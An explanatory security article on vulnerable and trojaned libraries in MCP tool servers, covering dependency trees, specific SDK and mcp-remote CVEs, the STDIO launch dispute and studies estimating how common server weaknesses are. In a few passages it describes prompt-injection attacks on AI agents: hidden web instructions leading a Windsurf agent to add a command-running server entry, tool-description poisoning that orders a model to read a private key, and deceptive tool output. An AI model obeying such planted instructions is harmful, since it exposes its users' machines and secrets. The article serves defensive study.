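# Vulnerable and Trojaned Libraries in AI Tool Servers: How One Compromised Component Can Affect Many Agents

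## What a tool server is and where its code comes from

Tool servers are programs that let AI agents act on other systems, for example by sending an email, querying a database or opening a web page when an agent's language model requests it. Most now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024 so that one server could work with many AI applications. Developers usually build servers on libraries, which are reusable code written by other people, and many servers use the same ones. A security flaw in a shared library, or malicious code that someone has added to it, may therefore put many agents at risk.

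### Hosts, clients and servers

The host is the AI application the user works with, such as the chat program Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. In the architecture described by the Model Context Protocol documentation, the host creates one client for each server, solely to maintain the connection. The host can use that connection to request a list of the server's tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. The host combines the tools from all its servers and presents them to the model. When the model picks a tool, the host sends the call to the server that provides it, which runs the tool and returns a result.

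The protocol leaves many decisions to the host application. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined 1,723 host applications on GitHub and found that only 37.2% wait for the user's approval before running a tool call. They also argue that a server is a dependency of the host, meaning outside software the host relies on, but that it lacks the tools programmers have for managing ordinary libraries. No package manager governs how a host declares its servers. Most of the applications (85.2%) list them in a file, but the file names follow no common convention.

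The same study found that 81.1% of the applications use an official SDK, a library that implements MCP for one programming language. Developers also use these SDKs to write servers, so the SDKs are an obvious candidate for a component that much of the field shares.

### Local and remote servers

A local server is a process on the user's machine. The host starts it and exchanges messages with it over the process's standard input and output, which is called stdio. A remote server runs on its operator's machines, and hosts reach it at a web address. The July 2026 revision of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), keeps both connection methods as standard transports. Anthropic's *MCP quickstart*, written for the coding agent Claude Code, recommends local servers for work that needs the user's browser, files or database connection. Hosted services such as the error tracker Sentry run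 remote servers.

Whether a tool server runs locally or remotely determines where a bad library does its damage. A local server typically has a single client, so a thousand users have a thousand separate installations, perhaps with different library versions. Each installation runs on a machine that holds one person's files and keys. A remote server typically has many clients, and one operator chooses the libraries for all of them.

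In FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*, an employee whose laptop was compromised by a trojaned library in March 2026 explains that the company then moved to a remote server so that the code would no longer run on users' machines and the company would control the one version in use. This better protects the files on users' machines, but the libraries now run on a server that handles every customer's requests.

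### One start-up, step by step

For a local server, the code usually arrives through a launcher, a command that downloads a package and runs it in one go. The common ones are npx for JavaScript and uvx for Python. The Model Context Protocol guide to local servers has a worked example, a server that lets Claude Desktop manage files. Its configuration entry consists of a label (`filesystem`), a command (`npx`), the option `-y`, the name of a package and two folders, the user's desktop and downloads. From there:

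1. Claude Desktop reads the entry when it opens. For servers that need a password or key to some online service, the entry often holds that as well, and the host hands it over at launch.
2. The host runs the command. The `-y` option approves the installation in advance, so no question appears on the screen.
3. If npx does not find the package on the machine, it turns to npm, the public package registry for JavaScript. The package's metadata names the libraries it needs and, for each, a version specifier: a rule for which versions will do. Those libraries have needs of their own, and npx works through them until nothing is missing.
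4. npx puts the whole collection in a cache folder.
5. npx starts the server, and the host asks it for its tools. If the process later dies unexpectedly, the Model Context Protocol specification advises the client to start it again.

A user may notice little of this. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, the first connection check can fail only because npx is still downloading.

The entry for the file server gives no version number, so the version installed depends on when it is downloaded. According to *Tools*, the documentation from uvx's developer, Astral, uvx downloads the newest version of a tool on the first run, then reuses its stored copy until someone clears or refreshes the store. Anthropic's example for a browser-control server specifies `@latest`. Two colleagues who copy the same line a week apart can therefore end up running different code. Writing an exact version into the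 entry fixes the version of the server package, but the libraries it depends on need further measures, such as a lock file that records the version of each one.

According to the guide, the new process "runs with your user account permissions" and can perform any file operation that the user could perform by hand. Only the server's own code limits it to the two folders in the entry. Claude Desktop's approval prompts don't stop a library from accessing files either, because they cover tool calls that pass through the host, and a library inside the server process can open a file directly. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that hosts run local servers in a sandbox with restricted access to files and network, but the configuration entry above doesn't include one.

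Anthropic's *Getting started with local MCP servers on Claude Desktop* describes one-click extensions that let users install servers without editing a configuration file or managing dependencies, though the servers still have them.

### Server registries and package registries

People looking for a server may start with a server registry, a public list of tool servers. This differs from a package registry, such as npm or its Python counterpart PyPI, and the difference affects who checks what. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* explains that the official server registry, still in preview, stores metadata such as descriptions and pointers, while the code stays on npm, PyPI or a similar site. In a sample entry from the Model Context Protocol documentation, an email server points to version 1.0.0 of one npm package, but the entry does not list the libraries that package depends on.

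The official registry verifies that a publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name. Its maintainers can manually remove malicious entries, but they leave code scanning to the package registries and to the marketplaces that reuse the list. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, worry that users will take a listing as a sign of approval when nobody has reviewed the code. Package names can also mislead. When they wrote, Slack had no official MCP server, but PyPI carried an unofficial package named `slack-mcp-server`.

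### The dependency tree

Programmers call the collection that a launcher downloads a dependency tree. Here is an invented one for a server that manages a diary:

```
diary-server
├── tool-sdk
│   ├── schema-check
│   └── web-request
│       └── header-reader
└── calendar-kit
    └── web-request (shared)
```

The direct dependencies of `diary-server` are `tool-sdk` and `calendar-kit`, which its author named. The other three libraries are transitive dependencies, which are installed because another dependency needs them. The user typed one name, and the launcher installs six packages. The server's author may never have heard of `header-reader`, but that library's code runs in the same process as everything else, with the same access to the user's files and keys.

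The tree can also change without any change to `diary-server`. If the maintainer of `web-request` publishes a release with an extra dependency, every new installation whose version rules accept that release will include the dependency. A ticket-booking server and a news-reading server might well use `web-request` too.

### When library code runs

A library on disk does nothing until its code runs, which can happen at several points, some much earlier than one might expect.

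Packages on npm may include scripts that run during installation, mainly so that the few packages containing C or C++ code can compile it. For years, npm ran these scripts for every package it installed, including indirect dependencies. *npm's defaults are bad* (2026) describes how an attacker exploited this by publishing a compromised release of axios, a JavaScript library for web requests. The release added one dependency, whose install script put a remote-control program on the machine. According to Socket, a software security company, almost every worm and credential stealer on npm since late 2025 ran at install time.

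Version 12 of npm, released in July 2026, blocks these scripts unless the user allows them. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) directs npx users to a separate approval setting. The rival tools pnpm and Bun had already switched to approval lists.

A Python package can also run code when the interpreter, the program that executes Python code, starts. The package can install a file ending in `.pth`, and Python executes certain lines in it at every start-up. According to Python's *site* documentation, this happens even if the program never uses the package. Python 3.15 begins to phase out those lines in favour of a `.start` file that names a function to call, and Python 3.18 will ignore the old lines. In *PEP 829*, the proposal behind the change, Warsaw (2026) cites recent attacks that relied on `.pth` files and concedes that a malicious package could still run code through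 the new mechanism. However, the change makes such code easier for auditors to find.

Library code ordinarily starts running at import, when a program loads the library. `diary-server` imports `tool-sdk`, which imports `web-request`, which imports `header-reader`, and any of them can run code as it loads, even before the agent has done anything. Most of a library's code, though, is inside functions and runs only when other code calls them. If `header-reader` mishandles an unusual web header, the mistake has no effect until the server receives one.

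A launcher downloads a server in order to run it at once, so installation, interpreter start-up and import can follow one another within seconds. This weakens the protection from npm's new default, which blocks install scripts. Blocking them helps a great deal when a package is installed but not run, for instance in a project that nobody runs that day. With a launcher, an attacker who can't use an install script can put the same code where import will trigger it.

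### Flawed libraries, trojaned libraries and hostile servers

Reports about insecure MCP servers tend to mix together problems with quite different causes. Errico and colleagues list several early incidents side by side, ranging from an accidental flaw to a deliberately malicious server. The accidental flaw was in `mcp-remote`, a package that connects hosts to remote servers and had more than 437,000 downloads. It let a malicious server run commands on the machine of a user who connected to it, and is listed as CVE-2025-6514 (a CVE is the public number for one known vulnerability). The deliberately malicious server was an unofficial one for the email service Postmark, which sent a hidden copy of every outgoing message to an attacker. Checking its libraries for known flaws would not have exposed it.

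The axios case lies between these. A trojaned library is a release to which someone has deliberately added hostile code, and the developers who build on it can be honest. Here the user chose a reputable server and its developer chose a reputable library, but an attacker had put hostile code into a release of that library.

Updating a library usually fixes an accidental flaw, but it is also how a trojaned release gets onto a machine. To exploit a vulnerable library, an attacker must get the right input to the right function, while a trojaned library can do harm just by running. A hostile server harms only the people who chose to install it, and removing it ends its access. A bad library puts at risk the users of every server that depends on it, directly or indirectly, and most of those users have never seen its name.

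The dependency tree alone does not show how many people a compromised library would affect in practice. Suppose `header-reader` sits beneath a thousand servers and someone plants hostile code in its next release. Some of those servers will keep using an older version. Others will not start that day, or will run in a sandbox with no valuable keys, and someone may withdraw the release within the hour.

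## Known vulnerabilities in the libraries

An accidental flaw in `header-reader` would affect the same thousand servers as hostile code, but an attacker could probably exploit it on only some of them. Most checks start with a list of installed libraries, but that list alone isn't enough to identify the exploitable servers.

A vulnerable dependency is a library, anywhere in a program's dependency tree, whose installed version contains an accidental flaw that an attacker could exploit in at least one program that uses it. The definition is specific to a version because `web-request` 1.4 may have a flaw that was fixed in 1.5. A program such as `diary-server` can contain a vulnerable dependency without giving an attacker any way to exploit it.

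Automatic checks find only flaws that someone has already reported, because they compare the library versions in the dependency tree with public vulnerability records. Most of these records have a CVE number.

### What a CVE record contains

OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities, has a typical record for the `mcp-remote` flaw, *CVE-2025-6514* (2025). It includes a one-sentence description, the range of affected versions, a link to the code fix, the name of the company that assigned the number and a severity rating. A tool can quickly check an installed copy against the version range. The record doesn't include how many people run those versions, how they have set them up or whether anyone has attacked them.

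The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, and the `mcp-remote` flaw scores 9.6. The attack comes over the network, is not complicated and needs no account on the victim's machine, though the user has to take some action first. The damage can spread beyond the flawed program, and the impact on confidentiality, data integrity and availability is rated high. The score is based on these features of a successful attack and does not measure how often the conditions for one arise.

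A flaw's severity score depends on who calculates it and how. One flaw in the Python SDK, discussed below, scores 7.6 in NVD's *CVE-2025-66416 Detail*, a page of the US government's vulnerability database, and 8.1 in vuln.today's *CVE-2025-66416* (2025). GitHub supplied both scores, using different versions of CVSS. Another Python SDK flaw, described in The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026), scores 7.5 for programs that log in by themselves and 6.5 where a person must start the login. That flaw had no CVE number as of 29 September 2026, about three weeks after the fixed versions came out, so a check that relied only on CVE numbers would have missed it.

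The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-25536* lists a TypeScript SDK flaw with a severity of 7.1 and an EPSS score of 0.0, which puts it near the bottom of the EPSS ranking. I still would not find that score very reassuring if I ran a shared server.

The flaw can expose one customer's data to another even without an attack, and such incidents would hardly show up in attack statistics.

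### Present, reachable, triggerable

A flaw is present when the installed version of the library is affected. It is reachable when the server, as built and configured, can run the faulty code. An attacker can trigger it when they can also create the conditions that make the code fail.

CVE-2026-25536, a flaw in the TypeScript SDK, has an EPSS score of zero but can send one client's data to another. Every request from an MCP client carries a number, which the client uses to match the response to the request. The SDK's clients all count up from 0, so two clients of the same server will send requests with the same numbers. According to the advisory text in Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-25536*, this causes a problem when a developer uses a single server object for all clients. The object records which connection is waiting for which number, so the second client's entry overwrites the first's and a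 response goes to the wrong client. This can happen even if the server has correctly checked what each client may see.

The flaw is present in any dependency tree with SDK versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3. It can be triggered only when a server shares one object among several connections and two clients send requests at about the same time. `diary-server`, running on a laptop with one host attached, could contain the flawed version for years and leak nothing. On a busy remote service that shares an object this way, an attacker would need only an ordinary account and time to wait for requests to coincide.

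Reachability can also change while the libraries stay the same. For example, when a developer moves a server from individual laptops to one shared web address, the server may start using faulty code that it didn't use before. An earlier assessment that the flaw didn't affect the server would then be unreliable.

### The login address in mcp-remote

When remote tool servers first appeared, most hosts could connect only to local ones. `mcp-remote` let those hosts use remote servers too. The host starts it as if it were a local server, and it relays messages to and from a remote server over the web. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025), by JFrog, the security company that found CVE-2025-6514, points to guides from Cloudflare, Auth0 and Hugging Face that featured the tool.

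Many remote servers require a login, so they give `mcp-remote` the address of a login page, which it opens in the user's browser. Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 did not check that this was an ordinary web address, so a malicious server could instead send text that made the user's computer run a command. JFrog used this to run commands of its choice on Windows. On macOS and Linux, it could start programs but had limited control over what they did. The user needed only to add the server to the host's configuration and let the host connect.

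Three pieces of code contributed to this flaw. A login function in the official TypeScript SDK accepted the address from the server, `mcp-remote` passed it on, and the small general-purpose package `open` opened it, using the PowerShell command interpreter on Windows. The CVE record names only `mcp-remote`, and that package's maintainer, Glen Maddern, made the fix there. SC Media's *Critical mcp-remote flaw could enable RCE when connecting AI clients* explains that version 0.1.16 cleans up the address before opening it. Maddern released that version in June 2025, the month before JFrog published. The Model Context Protocol now requires clients to accept only web addresses for logins and forbids them from opening those addresses through a command interpreter.

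Errico and colleagues cite 437,000 downloads, but the number of exposed users could be lower or higher. A package registry counts each time it delivers a file, so a build machine that reinstalls everything nightly adds 365 downloads a year. Conversely, a company may download a package once and copy it to hundreds of machines, and the registry counts only that one download.

The flaw affected only versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 of `mcp-remote`. An attacker could trigger it only if the user connected to a malicious or hijacked server, or used an unencrypted connection that someone on the local network could tamper with. A person who used the tool only to reach their employer's server over an encrypted connection was safe unless an attacker took over that server. JFrog reports that Cursor, Windsurf and the paid version of Claude Desktop became able to connect to remote servers directly in the weeks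 before the disclosure, so some users no longer needed the tool.

There is no public count of people who met all these conditions and were therefore at risk. The number was surely well below the download figure, but each of them could have lost control of their whole machine.

### Flaws in the official SDKs

The advisories for the official SDKs from late 2025 and 2026 include several flaws that put only certain kinds of installation at risk.

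The first pair of vulnerabilities arose because the SDKs left their protection against DNS rebinding off by default. Browsers normally stop a web page from talking to programs on the visitor's own computer as though they belonged to the same site. With DNS rebinding, an attacker gets around this by changing the address behind a website's name during the visit, so that the name leads to the visitor's machine. Unless the developer had set the SDK to refuse such requests, a malicious page could use the tools of a server running on the same computer.

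According to NVD, the weakness could be exploited only if the server communicated over HTTP and required no login, a combination that the project's own guidance already advised against. Servers that used stdio were safe. Version 1.23.0 of the Python SDK turned the protection on for common set-ups. OSV's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) records the same weakness in the TypeScript SDK, with a fix in 1.24.0.

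Both records date from 2 December 2025, which is consistent with Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*. Under that policy, maintainers who receive a report about one SDK check whether other SDKs have the same problem, so that they can release fixes and advisories together.

The wrong-client flaw recurred in the TypeScript library despite coordination between languages. The maintainers fixed it in version 1.26.0, and the OSV record, *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), is dated 4 February 2026. On 20 October they published an advisory for much the same flaw in versions 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 of the new server package. *MCP-SDK* (2026), an article on the German technology site KIberblick, reports that the official instructions for four add-on packages had shown developers the pattern that caused the leak, a single server object created at start-up. Anyone who followed the examples had probably copied the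 problem into their own code.

The Python SDK had a related weakness. GitLab's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026) explains that the SDK's HTTP servers matched a request to an existing session by the session identifier alone. Someone who learned or guessed the identifier could send messages on another client's session while logged in as themselves. Version 1.27.2 fixed this in July 2026.

The September 2026 flaw in the Python SDK put the connecting application at risk instead of the server. Its cause resembles that of the `mcp-remote` flaw. An application that needs to log in gets the details of the login service from the remote server, and affected versions did not always check those details. A malicious server could specify its own login service, or supply details that named the real service but directed the credentials elsewhere. The application would then send its client secret, which is effectively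 its password, and the temporary codes that prove a login is genuine.

Cycode, the security company that reported the problem, used credentials obtained this way to get a working access token from the real service. When a person had to approve the login, they saw the genuine page, so nothing looked wrong. Two of the affected login methods involve no person. The flaw was in versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1, and was fixed in 1.30.0 and 2.2.0. The Hacker News reports that servers built with the SDK and clients that use stdio were not at risk. Checking only tool servers would therefore miss the flaw, because the host is the component that needs the update.

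### How a fix reaches an installed server

Publishing a fixed version of a library does not update existing servers. Suppose the maintainers of `tool-sdk` release version 1.26.0 to fix a flaw. If `diary-server` accepts any 1.x version, new installations will get the fix without any work by the server's author. If the author has pinned an older version, they must change the version requirement and publish a new release. If `diary-server` depends on `tool-sdk` through another library, that library's author may have to update it first.

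`mcp-handler`, a package that builds on the TypeScript SDK, is an example of this intermediate step. Before version 1.1.0, it accepted SDK versions older than 1.26.0, including those with the wrong-client flaw. GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026), a separate advisory for `mcp-handler`, attributes the fault to the SDK. It appeared on 1 April 2026, eight weeks after the SDK's own record, so a developer who watched only for news about `mcp-handler` would not have heard about the problem in the meantime.

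The new release then has to replace the running copy. The operator of a remote server can do this once for everyone, but each local installation needs its own update. A launcher may keep reusing a stored copy, and a host that stays open for a week keeps running the old code all that time.

Some fixes also require work after the update. Of the five TypeScript advisories of 20 October 2026, KIberblick counts three for which installing the new version is not enough:

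- **Answers to the wrong client:** the developer must create a separate server object for each request or session.
- **Logins meant for another service:** the SDK accepted access tokens issued for a different service in the same organisation. The new check is off until the developer turns it on and makes a second change to supply the information it needs.
- **Memory exhaustion:** a single request, with no login, could crash the server by making it check an enormous number of items. The developer must set a limit.

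Upgrading alone does not fully fix the Python login flaw either. According to the advisory, "upgrading changes nothing" for the two login methods that work without a person until the developer also names the login service that the credentials belong to. Version 1.30.0 issues a warning about this, but Python hides that type of warning by default. The DNS rebinding fix covered servers created in the usual way, but GitLab tells developers who built theirs from lower-level parts to configure the protection themselves.

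The SDK version alone therefore doesn't show whether a server is vulnerable. A server on the newest SDK may still accept the wrong tokens because nobody set the option. Another may run an old SDK that every scanner flags, yet be safe from the wrong-client leak because its developer always created separate objects. Scanners are still the quickest way to find possible vulnerabilities, but someone has to read the advisory and the server's code to determine whether the server is affected.

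The maintainers chose to make the SDK refuse a second connection to the same object from version 2.3.0 onward. A server that shares one object between connections therefore stops working properly after the update until its developer rewrites that part. An obvious error is better than a silent leak, but an operator who updates without reading the advisory gets an outage, and the quickest way to end it is to reinstall the leaking version.

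### The dispute over STDIO start-up

In 2026 a security company and the maintainers of MCP disagreed over whether a central feature of the SDKs, the way they start local servers, was a vulnerability. The SDK runs whatever command the application gives it, then tries to communicate with the resulting process. If the command starts something other than an MCP server, the SDK reports an error, but the command has already run.

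OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a critical, systemic vulnerability that every developer who builds on the SDKs inherits. Its best evidence is the number of vulnerable products. The company reports more than 30 disclosures to individual projects and says it ran commands on six live platforms. In its technical account, OX Security argues that the SDK does not warn developers who pass user input straight into the command.

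The developers of Flowise, a tool for building AI agents, tried to guard against this danger by permitting only certain commands and removing special characters. OX bypassed both measures in one step by using an option of `npx`, a permitted command. OX concludes that application developers should not be left to solve this individually, because a change in the SDKs would protect all of them.

The maintainers' Model Context Protocol policy states that the client launches a local server as a process that may have the client's privileges, and that a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". On this view, the function is meant to run commands, and a user who can choose the command could have typed it into a terminal. The policy also states that stdio is not a sandbox and makes whoever deploys the server responsible for isolation.

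flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes Anthropic's reply to OX that the design does "represent a secure default". The blog's author promotes their own tool for the problem. The post also quotes LangChain, whose adapter library passes commands to the SDK. LangChain replied that application authors are responsible for checking input from untrusted sources.

The maintainers' remedy is a requirement for hosts, which Delimarsky (2025) proposed in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* and the project adopted. Hosts with one-click installation must show the full command and get the user's approval before running it. Delimarsky concedes that users may still approve a harmful command and that some hosts may implement the dialog badly.

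Whether these cases count as vulnerabilities depends mostly on who controls the configuration. When users edit a file on their own laptop, the SDK doesn't let them do anything they couldn't already do. On a web service, however, the person submitting the configuration usually doesn't own the machine that runs it. The website of Letta, a platform for AI agents, offered only remote connection types, but its servers still accepted a stdio configuration. By altering a request, OX Security could run commands on Letta's production machines from an ordinary account. LangFlow, another agent-building tool, gave a session token to anyone who requested one, and OX found 915 copies exposed to the internet. Both products let strangers choose what ran on someone else's computer, which is a vulnerability even by the maintainers' definition.

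The code editor Windsurf is harder to judge because its configuration file belongs to the user, but the AI agent can edit it. In OX's demonstration, the victim copied a harmless-looking prompt from a malicious website, and the site then served hidden instructions to the agent. The agent added a server entry, and the entry's command ran without further action by the user. Ownership of the file is the wrong test here, because a stranger's text determined what went into it. Cantina, another security company, has a more useful test, which is whether an untrusted source can influence the command through a model, a user's input or a writable file.

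OX does not make this distinction in its figures for scale. The 150 million downloads in its headline roughly match the sum of three numbers that flyingpenguin lists: 73 million for the Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP. LiteLLM and FastMCP build on the SDK, so one installation can count twice. More importantly, the total includes downloads to laptops where only the owner decides what to run.

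One of its proposed fixes, a list of permitted commands inside the SDK, would run into the same problem as Flowise, since ordinary users need `npx` and `npx` can run almost anything. Allowing only servers described in a prepared manifest would be stricter, but security would then depend on who controls the manifest, as it now depends on who controls the command. The most modest proposal is a setting that developers must explicitly switch on before the SDK accepts a command from outside the program. This would not stop careless developers, but it would give others the warning that OX found missing, and it would add little work for people who write their server commands by hand.

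SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* says it is fair to hold developers responsible for what they build, but that the number of successful break-ins suggests many are not meeting that responsibility. Both points seem right. The maintainers have the stronger argument about whether the word "vulnerability" applies, and OX has shown that the design makes it easy for developers to make a serious mistake.

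The choice of word has a practical effect because the SDK has no patched version to update to. Dependency checks have nothing to match, and each application must be fixed separately. Three of the ten affected products in OX Security's table had a patch when the table was published.

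## How common the weaknesses are

Published estimates of the share of tool servers with a security weakness range from about 1% to 70%. Much of the spread comes from differences in method. Some studies report every warning a scanner produces, while others check a sample of the warnings by hand, and the studies draw their servers from different sources. Most of the large studies cover only the code that the servers' authors wrote, so their figures are of little use for estimating how common weaknesses are in the libraries those servers use.

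### A census of the official registry

For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) downloaded the whole official MCP registry in August 2026, which listed 21,643 servers, and obtained source code for 14,353 of them. Most of the others listed no GitHub repository or one that no longer existed, and nobody knows whether their code is better or worse.

A scanner searched the code for 31 text patterns covering eight kinds of weakness. It flagged at least one possible weakness in 15.2% of the scanned servers and at least one serious one in 11.1%.

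Text patterns produce false alarms. In command injection, for example, text from outside the program becomes part of a command that the server runs. A pattern can find the line that runs a command, but it cannot show whether outside text ever reaches that line. Kraishan therefore labelled 414 items by hand: 294 of the scanner's findings (42 for each of seven weaknesses) and 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing. The scanner had no findings for the eighth weakness. Of the 294 findings, 165 were real, so the scanner's overall precision, the share of its findings that are real, was 0.56. Precision varied a great deal between weaknesses.

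The correction multiplies the observed share of servers by the precision for that weakness. For command injection:

1. The scanner flagged 152 of 14,353 servers, or 1.06%.
2. Of the 42 findings that Kraishan labelled, 7 were real, a precision of 0.17.
3. Multiplying 1.06% by 0.17 gives about 0.18%, or some 25 servers instead of 152.

With so few labels the result is rough. Kraishan's 95% interval runs from 0.09% to 0.32%, which is 13 to 46 servers.

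| Weakness | Servers flagged | Observed share | Precision | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without a login | 1,373 | 9.57% | 0.71 | 6.83% |
| Unpinned dependency | 425 | 2.96% | 0.93 | 2.75% |
| Fetches web addresses without checking them | 191 | 1.33% | 0.71 | 0.95% |
| Passes the caller's access token to another service | 98 | 0.68% | 0.79 | 0.54% |
| Careless handling of passwords and keys | 99 | 0.69% | 0.38 | 0.26% |
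| Broader permissions than the task needs | 127 | 0.88% | 0.24 | 0.21% |
| Command injection | 152 | 1.06% | 0.17 | 0.18% |

Kraishan estimates that about 7.6% of the scanned servers have at least one serious weakness, and most of those are open to the network without a login. The evidence is typically a line of code that lets the server accept connections from any machine, lets it accept requests from any website, or turns the login off. A missing login also exposes servers to some library flaws, such as the DNS rebinding flaw in the SDKs, that affect only servers without one.

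Still, Kraishan read code but did not contact any running servers. A company may run such a server behind a firewall or a gateway that requires a login. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study that probed live servers, argues that only probing can show whether a server enforces its access rules.

The figure for unpinned dependencies covers only version specifiers with no constraint at all. It leaves out rules such as "any 1.x version", so the other 97% of servers have not necessarily pinned any dependencies.

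Kraishan calls the corrected figures lower bounds because the correction removes false alarms but doesn't add the flaws the scanner missed. Two of the 120 unflagged files (1.7%) contained a real problem. If those 120 were typical, the scanner overlooked a problem in roughly 4,100 of the 248,817 files in the census, nearly as many as the 4,719 findings it reported. Both missed cases involved passing on an access token, so I trust the 0.54% figure for that weakness least. Two cases are weak evidence for any estimate, and one person did all the labelling, but I would not assume that 7.6% is close to the upper limit.

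### What the other studies counted

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, report vulnerabilities in 7.2% of the servers they scanned. They collected 1,899 servers but scanned only the 583 whose repositories had at least ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of a like, so the percentage has a smaller base than the abstract suggests. SonarQube, a general-purpose code checker, flagged 42 of the 583. The researchers reviewed a sample of the warnings by hand to test how they had grouped them, but did not measure how many warnings were false.

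The 7.2% figure and Kraishan's 7.6% are close mostly by coincidence, because the two studies counted largely different problems. Half of the servers that SonarQube flagged had exposed a credential, such as a key to a paid AI service. Kraishan's total for serious weaknesses leaves out careless handling of secrets, which the census rates as medium.

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected 67,057 servers from six registries and found 833 vulnerable ones. They searched for code flaws only in servers from four of the registries, and only where their program could extract the tools. Among the servers they searched, 1.2% to 4.44% were vulnerable, depending on the registry. Dividing 833 by all 67,057 servers gives 1.2%, which is too low because the total includes servers they did not search.

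Li and Gao's program, MCPInspect, combines the code checker Semgrep with an analysis of which functions are tools. They inspected 41 flagged servers by hand and confirmed 37, a precision of 90%. They counted a case as real if a tool's input flowed straight into a dangerous operation unchecked. Kraishan's scanner did far worse on command injection, probably in part because it matched text without following where the input went. Neither study ran the attacks against the servers it counted.

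Security companies often publish much higher numbers. Straiker's *The Supply Chain Under Every Agent* classifies 4,242 of 17,651 servers (24%) as vulnerable but gives no precision figure. Securin scanned 2,518 repositories and reports "live, exploitable" command injection in 70% of them. Applying the low precision that Kraishan measured for this weakness would reduce that 70% only to about 12%, still some 65 times Kraishan's corrected share, so false alarms at that rate cannot explain the whole gap.

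Securin's arithmetic is another reason to doubt the 70% figure, which I would not use for anything. Securin reports one library flaw in 1,101 servers and gives the share as 26.33%, though 1,101 of 2,518 is nearly 44%. It reports another flaw in fewer servers (778) but gives a higher share (28.28%).

Using a language model as the scanner does not remove the problem. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* scanned 19,000 servers with an agent built on Google's Gemini, which flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second agent using the same model removed obvious mistakes, leaving just over 15,000. An agent built on a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then checked a random 2,287 of the vulnerabilities and accepted only 438 (19%), which went to human reviewers. A count taken from the first step alone could therefore be several times higher than one based on Claude Haiku's assessments.

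### Hidden instructions in tool descriptions

In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions to the model in a tool's description, such as an order to read a private key before doing anything else. It is the most discussed attack specific to MCP, but Kraishan's scanner found no case of it among 14,353 servers. The 95% upper limit on the rate of such findings is 0.027%.

That limit is somewhat too low. The scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 repositories, and for that number the same formula gives an upper limit of about 0.09%. The result also covers only openly worded instructions, because the patterns would miss disguised ones.

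An attacker can put false or deceptive content in a tool's output, where a search of tool descriptions would not find it. In Li and Gao's experiments with four hosts, false error messages returned by a tool misled the models more often than false descriptions did. In a study by the company Island, reported by SecurityBrief, 0.8% of servers returned output with deceptive terminal codes, which can hide text or rewrite links on the user's screen.

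Hasan and colleagues, by contrast, report tool poisoning in 5.5% of servers. They used mcp-scan, a specialised program that needs a working installation of each server, and completed 73 scans. The 5.5% is therefore four servers. If the 73 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. They kept the percentage in the abstract of their April 2026 revision.

Definitions of poisoning also differ. Li and Gao found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions, most of them built to demonstrate the attack. One of the others was an email server whose description told the model to mark messages as handled after listing them. This instruction could go wrong if another server had a tool of the same name, but nothing suggests that its author meant harm. A scanner that flags every instruction will find far more "poisoning" than one that looks for orders to steal files or deceive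 the user.

### Servers that change under the same name

A scan describes a server on only one day, but Kraishan also compared successive registry entries for the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or remote address, and 40.6% had made at least one change that Kraishan calls silent, in which the identifiers stayed the same but the meaning or destination changed.

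Most of these silent changes are less alarming than they sound. About nine in ten of the servers with a silent change had an edited description, which the registry limits to 100 characters, and even a spelling correction would count as a change.

The more worrying group is the 370 servers that moved their remote address to a different host while keeping their registry name. Kraishan does not claim that any of these moves was malicious and thinks most were routine. But the registry entry looks the same whether a company has changed its hosting provider or an attacker has taken over, and the protocol does not notify users who have already installed the server.

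Outsiders can sometimes take over a server's abandoned domain or account name. *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes OX Security's survey of 15,465 listed servers, which shared 5,095 hostnames. OX found that 2.3% of the hostnames no longer led anywhere and that six belonged to expired domains, which anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. The new owner would receive requests from every agent still set up to use the old server. Li and Gao found a similar weakness on GitHub, where 212 listed servers pointed to deleted accounts whose names were free to claim, and another 304 pointed to the old names of renamed accounts. OX measured only where servers run, so its survey can't be used to estimate how many contain flawed code.

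The 51.1% figure also excludes every server with a single version. The same servers make up 21% of the whole registry. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the registry for 89 days and found that 75.2% of servers never changed their entry. Within any 30 days, about 11.9% changed something and 3.3% changed their description. The 5% of servers that changed most often accounted for 61% of the changes.

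Because the same servers keep changing, the common shortcut of compounding the daily rate overestimates how many change in a month. On a typical day, 1.465% of entries change. If changes were spread randomly across servers, the share changed after 30 days would be 1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰, or 35.8%. The measured share is a third of that.

Bharti tested how well it would work to recheck only the servers that change most, ranking servers by their past changes. Rechecking the top 5% would have caught 26% to 29% of the already listed servers that changed later. Roughly half of all the servers that changed were new arrivals with no history to rank. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever it changes and regularly sweeping the whole registry.

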